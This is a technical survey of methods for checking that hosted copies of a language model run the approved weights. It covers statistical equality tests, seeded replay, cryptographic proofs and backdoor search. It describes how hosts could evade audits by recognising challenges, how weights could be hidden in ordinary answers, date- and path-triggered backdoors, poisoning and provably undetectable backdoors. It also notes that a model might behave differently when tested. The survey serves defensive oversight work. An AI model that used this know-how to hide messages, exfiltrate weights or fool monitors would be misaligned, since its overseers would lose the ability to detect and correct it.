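Testers do not need a benchmark or a right answer to tell whether two models differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a host and from a reference, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt,

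MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

where E means the average, *y* and *y*′ are separate answers from the reference, *z* and *z*′ are separate answers from the host, and *k* measures how similar two answers are. The result is zero if answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source.

For example, suppose a healthy model answers a question "yes" half the time and an altered one does so 70% of the time. Let *k* be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they do not. Two healthy answers match with probability 0.5, and two altered answers match with probability 0.58. A healthy answer matches an altered one with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

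This exact-match measure is of little use for longer answers, since a model almost never writes the same paragraph twice. Gao and colleagues instead used the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *z*) = Σᵢ 1{*yᵢ* = *zᵢ*}.

The tester can check whether an MMD is too large to be chance by mixing the two sets of answers, splitting them at random many times, and counting how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large as the original.

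In simulations, the models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. The alterations were several levels of reduced precision and watermarks, which subtly change word choices so that the text can be identified later. With ten answers per passage and a 5% false alarm rate, the median chance of detecting an alteration was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could also detect extra training on a subject unrelated to the prompts. After a model was trained on a single pass through a set of programming examples, the test detected the change in its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time, so an overseer may not need to guess the purpose of tampering to notice it.

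In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. They counted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as acceptable, set the false alarm rate of each test at 1%, and repeated each test ten times. A single audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services failed. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the published weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did, although this does not prove that Perplexity had substituted another model.

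### One question at a time

A host might notice that someone keeps sending the same prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the host only once and repeats it on the reference model instead. The prompts come from real conversations, so they resemble ordinary traffic.

1. Send a prompt to the host and record its answer.
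2. Generate *m* answers to the same prompt with the reference, for instance 100.
3. Give every answer a score. For each token in the answer, the reference lists all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' positions in those lists.
4. Compute the host's rank *r*, the share of reference answers that have a lower score than the host's answer. Ties count as a random fraction.
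5. Repeat with *n* different prompts and test whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the models match, the host's answer is just one more draw from the reference's distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the host's model tends to choose less likely words, too many ranks will be close to 1. The test measures unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

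ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²,

where *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest rank. The fraction (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where that rank would be if the ranks were perfectly spaced. With 100 prompts, ω² averages about 0.17 for matching models and exceeds 0.46 only 5% of the time. If all the ranks were spread evenly over the upper half of the range, it would be about 8.3.

Zhu and colleagues tested hosts that used a substitute for only some requests. They varied the substitute's share from zero to all of the traffic and averaged the chance of detection over that range, with 100 calls to the host per test:

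| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B with 4-bit weights | 39% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B with 4-bit weights | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 9B with 8-bit weights | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B with 8-bit weights | 5% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B with a hidden prompt that removes its restraints | 89% | 77–80% |

Neither test reliably found the 8-bit versions, whose answers are very close to those of the originals. A hidden system prompt was the easiest to detect because it changes what the model says much more than rounding its weights does.

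The rank test also tolerates harmless differences in formatting. When Zhu and colleagues tested real hosts, the MMD test flagged one Mistral service in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19% of trials. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

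The rank test needs 10,000 reference answers for 100 prompts, so auditing one host this way takes a lot of computation. But an overseer of 10,000 copies could give them all the same prompts and reuse those answers, so it would need only one reference answer per copy. With that many copies, the overseer would need a false alarm rate well below 5%. The prompts would also have to reach the copies separately, or the host would see the same 100 questions repeatedly.

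### Questions on the edge

Some questions are far more sensitive to small changes in a model than others. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely start of the answer. They ask these questions with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, at its lowest setting. At temperature zero, a model normally chooses its most likely token, but when two tokens tie, it may choose either.

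If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by *g* and the temperature is *T*, it chooses the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*g*/*T*)). If an alteration turns a tie into a gap of 0.01, this probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%.

Perfect ties should almost never happen, but computers round the scores, which can create ties, and small variations in how they process each request can change which answer wins a near-tie. Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. Their method, B3IT, then sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier ones per prompt. Fifteen new answers are enough because an unchanged model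 that was evenly split between two answers on each prompt would give three identical answers to all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

On nine small models with known alterations, B3IT gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The MMD test reached 61% at the same cost and 88% at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues also found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial services they searched. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

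B3IT compares a service with its own past, so it would not detect a host that had served the wrong model from the beginning. It is also less suitable for comparing copies with each other, because a border input for one host's version of a model was only moderately more likely to be one for another host's. Healthy copies on different chips might therefore break the same tie differently.

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for identifying a model's exact configuration, including its system prompt, temperature and precision. The model is asked to write a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Models do this badly, and the sequences depart from randomness in different ways for each configuration. A program computes 57 statistics for each sequence, many of them from a standard test of random number generators, and compares them with those of known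 configurations. Among 237 configurations of 25 models, it identified the right one 77% of the time after 32 queries.

An overseer is usually looking for a configuration that nobody has recorded, and FLIPS is much worse at detecting those. When a tenth of the configurations were new, it flagged 41% of the new ones, and only 23% of its flags were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, if 20 of 10,000 copies were deviant, it would flag about eight of the deviants and about 1,500 healthy copies.

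### Faults that come and go

Most of these tests measure how far a host's answers are from the reference on average. Wu and colleagues distinguish hosts that deviate persistently, for example by always using low-precision weights, from hosts that deviate only intermittently because a few of their machines are bad. To express the difference, they divide a host's service into short windows of time. If *L_b* is the distance from the reference in window *b*, the average deviation is

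*A* = E[*L_b*],

and for a task that spans *m* windows, the amount by which the worst window is expected to exceed that average is

*X*(*m*) = E[max(*L*₁, …, *L_m*)] − *A*.

Suppose one host deviates by 0.1 in every window, while another deviates by 10 in one window out of 100 and not at all in the rest. Both average 0.1. In a task that spans 50 windows, the worst deviation is always 0.1 on the first host, but has a 39% chance of being 10 on the second. *X*(50) is zero for the first host and about 3.9 for the second.

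Moonshot's tool-call test has the same weakness. A host could still score 80% while sending about 15% of its requests to a deployment as inaccurate as Nebius's and the rest to a healthy one.

*Ventor-QTest* therefore has a separate test for each kind of deviation. For the average, it asks a host 12 prompts repeatedly, collecting 600 one-token answers, and compares how often each answer occurs with the reference's probabilities. To look for extremes, it has the host write 20 long texts and examines each one separately. For every token *y_t*, it computes how much more surprising the token was than the reference would expect:

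*e_t* = −log *p_t*(*y_t*) − *H*(*p_t*).

Here *p_t* is the reference's probability distribution for the next token, and *H* is the average surprise of a token drawn from that distribution. If the host runs the same model, *e_t* averages zero. The deviation of a text is the absolute value of the mean of *e_t* over its 500 tokens.

Wu and colleagues tried this on seven services offering a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's own service showed no deviation on average, while all six outside hosts deviated by a statistically significant amount. Typical texts from the host StreamLake deviated less than those from any other service, including DeepSeek's, but its worst texts deviated more than those from every other host except DigitalOcean.

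DigitalOcean passed 83% of the programming tasks that required the shortest answers and 14% of those that required the longest. An intermittent fault would cause this pattern, since it has more chances to occur in a longer answer. But longer tasks may also be harder, and the gap between DigitalOcean and a comparison service did not grow steadily with length. Wu and colleagues treat the intermittent fault as a tentative explanation. Twenty texts are also too few to find rare faults. If one text in 100 were bad, a sample of 20 would miss the fault 82% of the time.

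### Hosts that answer selectively

A dishonest host can decide, request by request, whether to use the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues describe its answers to a prompt *x* as a mixture,

(1 − *q*(*x*)) × genuine model + *q*(*x*) × substitute,

where *q*(*x*) is the probability that the host uses the substitute. The host wants *q* to be low for challenges and high for everything else. The simplest way is to look up each request in a list of published test questions, and Wu and colleagues point out that this defeats any audit that uses only those questions.

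An auditor can prevent lookups and prepared answers by putting a fresh secret value, called a nonce, in each question. The host may still recognise the type of question on arrival, because few customers ask for a random sequence of "car" and "sun" or send a single meaningless token at temperature zero. Changing the two words for each audit would not make the request look more ordinary.

The host also doesn't need to recognise challenges very accurately, because when it mistakes an ordinary request for a test, it only has to run the genuine model once. Suppose it uses the genuine model for the 10% of traffic that looks most like a test, and this includes 95% of the challenges. Customers then get the substitute 90% of the time, but the auditor gets it only 5% of the time. The MMD falls with the square of that share, so the auditor needs roughly 400 times as many answers as it would if the host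 always used the substitute. An audit that needed 250 answers would now need 100,000, and that many requests from one source would look suspicious.

Challenges that resemble real requests make selective answering harder. In the GPT-2 experiments in *Trust from afar*, the choice of challenges mattered more than the kind of alteration. One program switched models during an audit. It passed when the challenges consisted of repeated tokens, which it could recognise, but a single challenge from a varied mixture exposed it. Zhu and colleagues used real conversations, which should be even harder to recognise, but they did not test a host that knew how their method worked. Such a host could use the genuine model only for prompts where the substitute's answers would get unusual ranks.

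No statistical test alone can rule out switching. If a host recognises every challenge and answers it with the genuine model, its answers have the same distribution as an honest host's, so any test will flag both equally often, however good or numerous the challenges are. The host could recognise an audit without reading the questions, for instance from the account that sends them. Even if the host is honest, the model itself might recognise a test and change its behaviour.

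Zhou and colleagues define service integrity as a promise that, for every request in a customer's workload, the answer must come from nearly the same distribution as the model the customer paid for, and the bill must match the tokens used. A challenge can check only whether the host kept this promise when answering that challenge. *Trust from afar* therefore proposes that the host attach a zero-knowledge proof to every response, showing that the model it committed to produced that response.

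## Replaying a random sample of a model's outputs

Replaying logged answers prevents this kind of selective answering, because the overseer chooses which answers to check only after the operator has committed to the log. The overseer also doesn't need test questions, since the log holds ordinary requests with their answers and sampling seeds.

Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, and each token needs a separate pass through the weights. A verifier already has the finished answer, so it can run the prompt and answer through the model in one pass, called prefill, and see what the model would have predicted at every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of writing, so a check takes roughly a fifth to a third as much computing as the original answer. *VeriLLM*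 reports an overhead of only 1%, but it calculates this as the prompt's share of all the tokens. That formula ignores the work of processing the answer and equals 1% only when the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt.

### Why two honest runs differ

Honest runs with the same seed often produce different text, so the verifier can't simply compare tokens. The text differs because rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds numbers. On a busy server, that order depends on how many requests the chip is processing together, and so on what other customers are doing. It also varies with the type of chip, the number of chips that share the model, and the serving software.

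These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and it then generates the rest of its answer from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model, set to always choose its most likely token, gave 80 different answers when it was run 1,000 times on the same request. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeat runs on a GPU differed from the first run.

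Software can prevent this by keeping the order of additions the same whatever else the server is doing, as RepOps does. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach. *LLM-42* instead lets the server generate tokens in the ordinary, faster way, then rechecks them and rolls back any that don't match. Reported slowdowns from deterministic software range from about 60% for an early version in 2025 to about 5% for a more recent one. *Vosti* (2026) describes a deterministic system that is about as fast as ordinary ones when most of the work is generating tokens, and uses an automated prover to check that selected operations always give identical bits.

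Getting the same bits from different chips is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for the model's linear layers, which are matrix multiplications. So an operator with several kinds of chip and its own serving software may still need a check that tolerates small differences.

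### Scoring a token against a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, is such a check. It relies on how most serving programs pick tokens. The model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. The program adds random noise to every logit and picks the token with the highest total:

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*,

where *ℓᵢ* is the logit, *T* is the temperature, and *gᵢ* is noise from a Gumbel distribution. A program can generate this noise as −ln(−ln *u*), with *u* drawn evenly between 0 and 1. With this kind of noise, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires, which is why the procedure is called the Gumbel-Max trick. The seed determines all the noise, so a verifier with the same seed adds the same numbers as the copy did. If both follow the same sampling rules, only a difference in their logits can lead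 them to different tokens.

1. The verifier runs the prompt and the logged answer through its own model to get the logits at every position.
2. It regenerates the noise from the seed and finds the token with the highest total, which is the one it would have picked.
3. It subtracts the logged token's total from that highest total. The result is the logged token's score, which is zero if the two tokens are the same.
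4. It caps very high scores so that a few outliers don't dominate. A token that the sampling settings should have ruled out gets the maximum.
5. It averages the scores over many tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the model is completing "The sky is" at a temperature of 1, and only three tokens are possible:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise from the seed | Total | Score if logged |
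|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2.00 | 55% | 0.31 | 2.31 | 0.02 |
| grey | 1.50 | 33% | 0.83 | 2.33 | 0 |
| clear | 0.50 | 12% | −0.40 | 0.10 | 2.23 |

The verifier would pick "grey". If rounding raised the copy's logit for "blue" by 0.03, the copy would pick "blue", which would score only 0.02. "Clear" would score 2.23, although the model picks it 12% of the time. The model equality tests described earlier could not flag a single "clear", because they only compare how often answers occur. With the seed, the verifier knows that "clear" should not have come up this time.

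The verifier always reads the logged text, so one changed token doesn't disturb the comparison at later positions. To set the threshold, the verifier generates answers with the correct settings on trusted machines and measures how much the scores of these answers vary.

### What the scores can detect

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each configuration. They report that over 98% of an honest provider's tokens match the verifier's, though their detailed results range from 95% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, chips and software.

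Many tokens match even when something is wrong, because most words are easy to predict from the text before them. Models with 4-bit weights matched on 92% to 93% of tokens, and models run with the wrong seed matched on 76% to 85%. The verifier therefore has to combine evidence from many tokens.

For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9993. AUC is the chance that a batch from the altered model scores higher than an honest batch. An overseer of thousands of copies also needs few false alarms, so a stricter version of the measure is more informative. It counts only thresholds that flag less than 1% of honest batches. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

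| Alteration | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The honest batches in this comparison came from two types of GPU, which made honest scores more variable and the small temperature change undetectable. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

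Differences in serving software caused a larger problem. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran correctly on Hugging Face's software and the verifier used vLLM, the average score was 0.06, slightly higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights on vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest baseline, reasoning that users must decide which differences to accept. An overseer whose copies run on several platforms would do better to calibrate a separate threshold for each, since a single threshold could flag every correctly running copy on one of them.

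Averaging can also hide rare faults. In one simulated bug, the program chose 1% of tokens at random from the two most likely candidates, ignoring their logits. In the mixed-hardware test, the average score did not detect this bug, but a statistic that used only the most extreme 0.01% of scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Once the verifier has the scores, computing several such statistics takes almost no extra computation.

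The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check, cross-entropy, measures how unlikely the logged tokens are under the verifier's model. A provider can run a 4-bit model, whose tokens are slightly too unlikely on average, and lower the temperature until the average is right. The cross-entropy check then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model.

Customers of commercial hosts usually can't obtain the seed, but they can set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five hosts of a small Llama model, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the published 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three hosts deviated more, but two used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their deviation.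 A dishonest host could pass this audit by using the genuine model only when the temperature is zero.

### Checking the computation but not the choice of words

Tokens reveal little about a model's internal calculations, because many slightly different calculations lead to the same token. Two other methods compare activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model. Every 32 tokens, TOPLOC records the 128 largest activations of the last layer and compresses them to 258 bytes. Activation-DiFR multiplies all the activations at a position by a random matrix that the provider and verifier share, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few. The verifier repeats the calculation and measures the distance between its result and the provider's.

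Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It doesn't require a shared seed, but the provider has to modify its software to record the activations.

Neither method checks how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write any text, such as an advertisement, run the genuine model over it, and submit the resulting activations. These would match the verifier's, because the verifier runs the same model over the same text. Both methods still prevent a provider from saving money with a cheaper model, since it must run the genuine one to produce the activations. But an overseer who worries about what the copies write also needs the seed check.

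### Stolen weights hidden in ordinary answers

The choice of words matters most if an attacker has taken over the server. An operator can limit most of the data that leaves a data centre, but it has to let answers to customers through. The attacker could hide the model's weights in those answers, for example by choosing between two equally natural words to send each bit. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, analyse this as a game:

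1. The game draws a random seed and a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights.
2. The attacker on the server writes an answer that encodes the string.
3. A "warden" who knows the seed examines the answer. If the warden flags it, the attacker loses.
4. Otherwise, an accomplice outside tries to recover the string from the answer, and the attacker wins if every bit is right.

A good warden rarely flags honest answers and leaves the attacker with hardly more than the 1 in 2^*n* chance of guessing the string.

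Rinberg and colleagues bound how much any attacker could send by counting the tokens the warden would accept at each position. If it would accept *k* tokens, the attacker can send at most log₂ *k* bits there. In the example above, a warden that tolerated scores up to 0.05 would accept "blue" or "grey", which allows one bit. Most positions have only one acceptable token, so the attacker can send nothing there.

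For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this bound was under 0.5% of what the attacker could send by choosing freely from the whole vocabulary, which gives the 200-fold slowdown the study reports. If a server sent out a terabyte of answers a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one.

The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because an attacker who chose tokens freely would produce gibberish that even a crude filter would notice. Half a percent of the roughly 17 bits in a free choice is about 0.09 bits per token. In the *DiFR* experiments, the same model's ordinary text contained about 0.4 bits of randomness per token, which is roughly the most an attacker could hide without changing the text's statistics. The shared seed would slow an attacker that careful by roughly a factor of five. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different prompts and an attacker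 could ask for unusually random text. On the other hand, the 0.5% is an upper limit that real attacks might not reach.

Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as less than 10⁻² (1%) in their abstract, but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in their list of contributions. The second figure is more likely to be right, because their graphs show the rate in percent. The rate applies to single tokens. If tokens raised false alarms independently, 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm at a rate of 1%, and about 5% would at a rate of 0.01%.

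Even the lower false alarm rate leaves out some honest tokens that fail the check. About 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the worst possible score, so the researchers call a failed token "dangerous" only if it is also far down the model's list of likely tokens, and "suspicious" otherwise. The false alarm rate counts only the dangerous tokens.

The bound also depends on the attacker having no influence over the seeds. If the attacker could retry a request with different seeds until an honest answer happened to encode the next few bits, every answer would pass replay. The logs must be accurate, the choice of sample must be secret, and the attacker must have no other way to send data, such as varying the delay before each answer.

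### How much to replay

Suppose each of 10,000 copies writes 1,000 answers a day, and the overseer replays one answer in 1,000. If 20 copies have altered weights, each day's sample will include about 20 of their answers, and the chance that it includes none is about one in 500 million. If each answer is 500 tokens long, one or two of these answers would usually be enough to reveal 4-bit weights.

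Catching a copy that cheats only once still requires checking nearly every answer. Replaying 95% of all answers would increase total computing by roughly 20% to 30%. That might be acceptable for copies that can move money or change important code.

Plan A, a 2026 proposal that includes ways to verify what data centres compute, would use replay to check that they are not secretly training models. The inspectors might not own the same chips, in which case each replay would take more computing than the original task. Suppose their replay server has 1% of the data centre's computing power and each replay takes ten times as much computing as the original. The server can then replay one task in 1,000. An operator could run about 1,000 forbidden tasks on average before one was sampled, and would have only a 5% chance of running 3,000 without any being sampled. This is reassuring only if each task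 is small, because a single task of unlimited size could be an entire training run.

Some overseers may not be allowed to hold the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case that divides the model into blocks of layers. The provider commits to the numbers that pass between blocks, and the customer later chooses a block to check. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot interfere with, recomputes that block and reports only whether the result matches the committed numbers. The weights stay with the provider, and the protected area needs enough memory for only one block. But if a model has eight blocks and the provider falsified one, checking one block at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

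### Proofs instead of replay

A verifier can use cryptography to check an answer without the weights or special hardware. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a model with certain committed weights produced this answer from this prompt.

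These proofs also rely on random checks. The prover turns the computation into equations, commits to all their values, and must then show that the equations hold at random points it couldn't predict when it committed. This encoding spreads any error so widely that a false computation fails at almost every point. A few checks can therefore expose one wrong operation among billions, which replaying a small sample of operations would almost certainly miss.

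A 2024 system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Proofs have quickly become faster since then. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof for a 32-billion-parameter model takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU for 4,096 tokens. Proofs with this system take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and cost about 6.4 cents for a request of that length.

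Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a model's secret weights, so the system suits only open-weight models. It also requires the operator to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding would otherwise make the result ambiguous. This version's most likely token matched the 16-bit model's at 86% of positions. Two other models lost less than two percentage points on a standard knowledge test and a mathematics test when converted to whole numbers.

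Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. Solberg says it proves answers from a 400-billion-parameter Llama model, with about 16 billion parameters active per token, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. By default it checks only one token in each window of 1,024, and it doesn't check random sampling, so it doesn't verify some of the choices that a shared seed would fix.

An overseer can ask for proofs after the answers exist, so it can request them for only a random sample of tokens. Suppose a data centre sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs. If proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it, the data centre can prove one token in a billion, and a cheat could on average falsify about a billion tokens before the overseer asked for a proof of one. At a few bytes per token, that is only a few gigabytes of hidden data.

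But this estimate is far too low. To prove a single token from the beginning, the operator must prove the computation for all the text before it, which could multiply the work by 10,000 for a long conversation. The operator can avoid this by committing to the intermediate results stored for earlier tokens and proving only the latest step. But each step also produces new intermediate results, perhaps 30 kilobytes per token in a very large model, and a cheating operator could falsify those too. A billion steps could therefore hide about 30 terabytes, five times the size of a 3-trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight.

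With Sable's overhead, the same 0.1% would be enough to prove one complete answer in 50,000, including all the text before it. 50,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each would hold less than half a gigabyte of hidden data, even if a cheat filled them all.

A proof can also cover only a sample of the model. *Seal, Then Sample* commits to a model of up to 70 billion parameters in 163 pieces and proves five of them. Checking the proof takes 46 seconds, but processing each answer takes about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it to run the whole-number version of the model. If the five pieces are drawn at random and only one of the 163 is false, a single audit has a 3% chance of finding it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reveals only a random path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the customer sees the weights along that path and gets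 much weaker assurance about the rest of the network.

### When the right computation gives the wrong answer

Proofs have the same limit as replay. Both pass a harmful answer if the specified model gives that answer to the recorded input. When a copy obeys hostile instructions in a web page, or a backdoor responds to its trigger, the proof is valid and the replay score is zero or close to it.

A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 answers will also pass, because replaying the bad answer with the same seed produces it again. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that their method does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

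For agents, the recorded input includes everything their tools returned, and replay reuses it without checking it. If someone falsified a search result before it reached the copy, the copy's response will still match the replay. The overseer would have to check the search result separately, for instance against the search company's own records.

A matching replay at least narrows the search for a cause. If the log is accurate, the overseer can rule out altered weights and faulty hardware, and look for the cause in the input or in the model as specified. It can then rerun the model on a changed input. If deleting one web page from the record makes the harmful action disappear, that page probably triggered it. If the action persists, the overseer can generate the answer again with thousands of new seeds to estimate how often every other copy would do the same. But someone has to notice the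 harmful answer first, because replay doesn't flag answers that match.

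## Hidden triggers that random challenges rarely hit

Replay does not flag a backdoor in the approved weights, so an overseer who wants to find one by testing has to send a challenge that contains the trigger. If a fraction ε of challenges contain the trigger, the overseer needs about 3/ε independent challenges for a 95% chance of hitting it.

If one challenge in 1,000 contains the trigger, 3,000 challenges are enough. But if the trigger is one of the roughly 309 million six-letter strings, and each challenge contains one string drawn at random, the overseer needs about 930 million challenges. Working through a list without repeats lowers this to 293 million. The overseer could also put 1,000 strings in each challenge, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. That would lower the number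 to about 293,000, which is practical. But a trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion possibilities, and even with 1,000 possibilities in each challenge, the overseer would need over 100 billion challenges.

The overseer must also recognise the response as harmful. This is easy if the model insults the user and hard if it writes code with a subtle security hole.

### When every copy has the backdoor

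If an attacker has loaded a backdoored file on only 20 of 10,000 copies, the overseer can find all 20 by hashing each copy's weights, without knowing the trigger. A backdoor in the approved file itself is harder to detect, because which copies misbehave then depends on their inputs.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors that make an agent take a harmful action, such as sending out private data. It found that ordinary-looking file paths can serve as triggers and that the attack succeeds more often in larger models. If 20 of 10,000 agents are working on computers that contain such a path, those 20 are the deviant minority, and a different 20 may be deviant the next day. A challenge in a fresh session would not include the path.

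Other triggers may make the copies deviate all at once, leaving no minority to find. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained on pairs of conversations that are identical except that one has a 2026 date in its system prompt and ends with a hidden call that sends data out. Every copy whose system prompt includes the current date would become deviant on January 1, 2026.

The overseer can still give a copy the same task with several different dates, or with and without a certain file path, and look for changes in behavior that the date or path should not cause. This needs no reference, but the overseer has to guess what kind of trigger to look for, as the testers did in the GPT-2 experiments in *Trust from afar*. Some conditions are harder to vary, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. Having many copies only makes the search faster. If each of 10,000 copies receives a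 different candidate trigger, the overseer can test 10,000 candidates in one round, while with a shared challenge it would test the same one 10,000 times.

Attackers may not need access to the developer's systems to plant a backdoor. *SilentCall* cites a 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data.

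### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can plant backdoors that no realistic amount of computing would find. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it alter a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it. If the bank tests the classifier on random applications, almost none of them will contain the right alteration.

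A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Let *A* be any test whose running time grows at most polynomially with *n*, a security setting such as the length of the key. The difference

|Pr[*A* flags the honest model] − Pr[*A* flags the backdoored model]|

must shrink faster than 1/*n*^*c* for every constant *c*. With query access, *A* can only send inputs and read the outputs. With full access, *A* also receives the complete description of the model, including its weights.

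In their simplest construction, the attacker divides the numbers in the input into *n* groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The bit determines whether the count of non-negative numbers in that group must be odd or even, and the backdoor activates only if every group meets its requirement. A random input activates it with probability 2^(−*n*), so with *n* = 128 an overseer would need about 10³⁹ random challenges. An attacker who knows the bits needs to flip the sign of at most one number per group, plus one more number to choose the output.

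Anyone who reads this model's weights can learn the secret bits, so Goldwasser and colleagues replace the lock with a digital signature scheme, which has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures.

1. The attacker builds the public key and the checking procedure into the model.
2. The model treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
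3. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output that the message specifies. Otherwise it works normally.
4. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message with the private key and puts the signature in the input.

Without the private key, even someone who reads the weights cannot find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. But they may notice the checking procedure, so this backdoor is undetectable only with query access. Two other constructions are undetectable even with full access, though they cover far fewer models:

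| Access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine functions | Certain problems about lattices, or regular grids of points, are hard |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a standard type of artificial neuron | Finding a faint pattern planted in random data is hard |

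In the full-access constructions, the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A check that repeats the training would therefore pass unless the verifier also controlled the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers or that several parties generate them jointly. Unlike the signature version, these backdoors use the same key for every input, so an observer who has seen one triggered input can trigger others.

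### What the theorem leaves open

The full-access results do not cover language models. They apply to networks whose hidden layer stays random while training adjusts only the output layer, whereas training a language model changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights would survive training that changes every layer. An attacker could add a signature checker to a language model by hand, but the theorem does not guarantee that the checker would stay hidden from someone who examines the weights.

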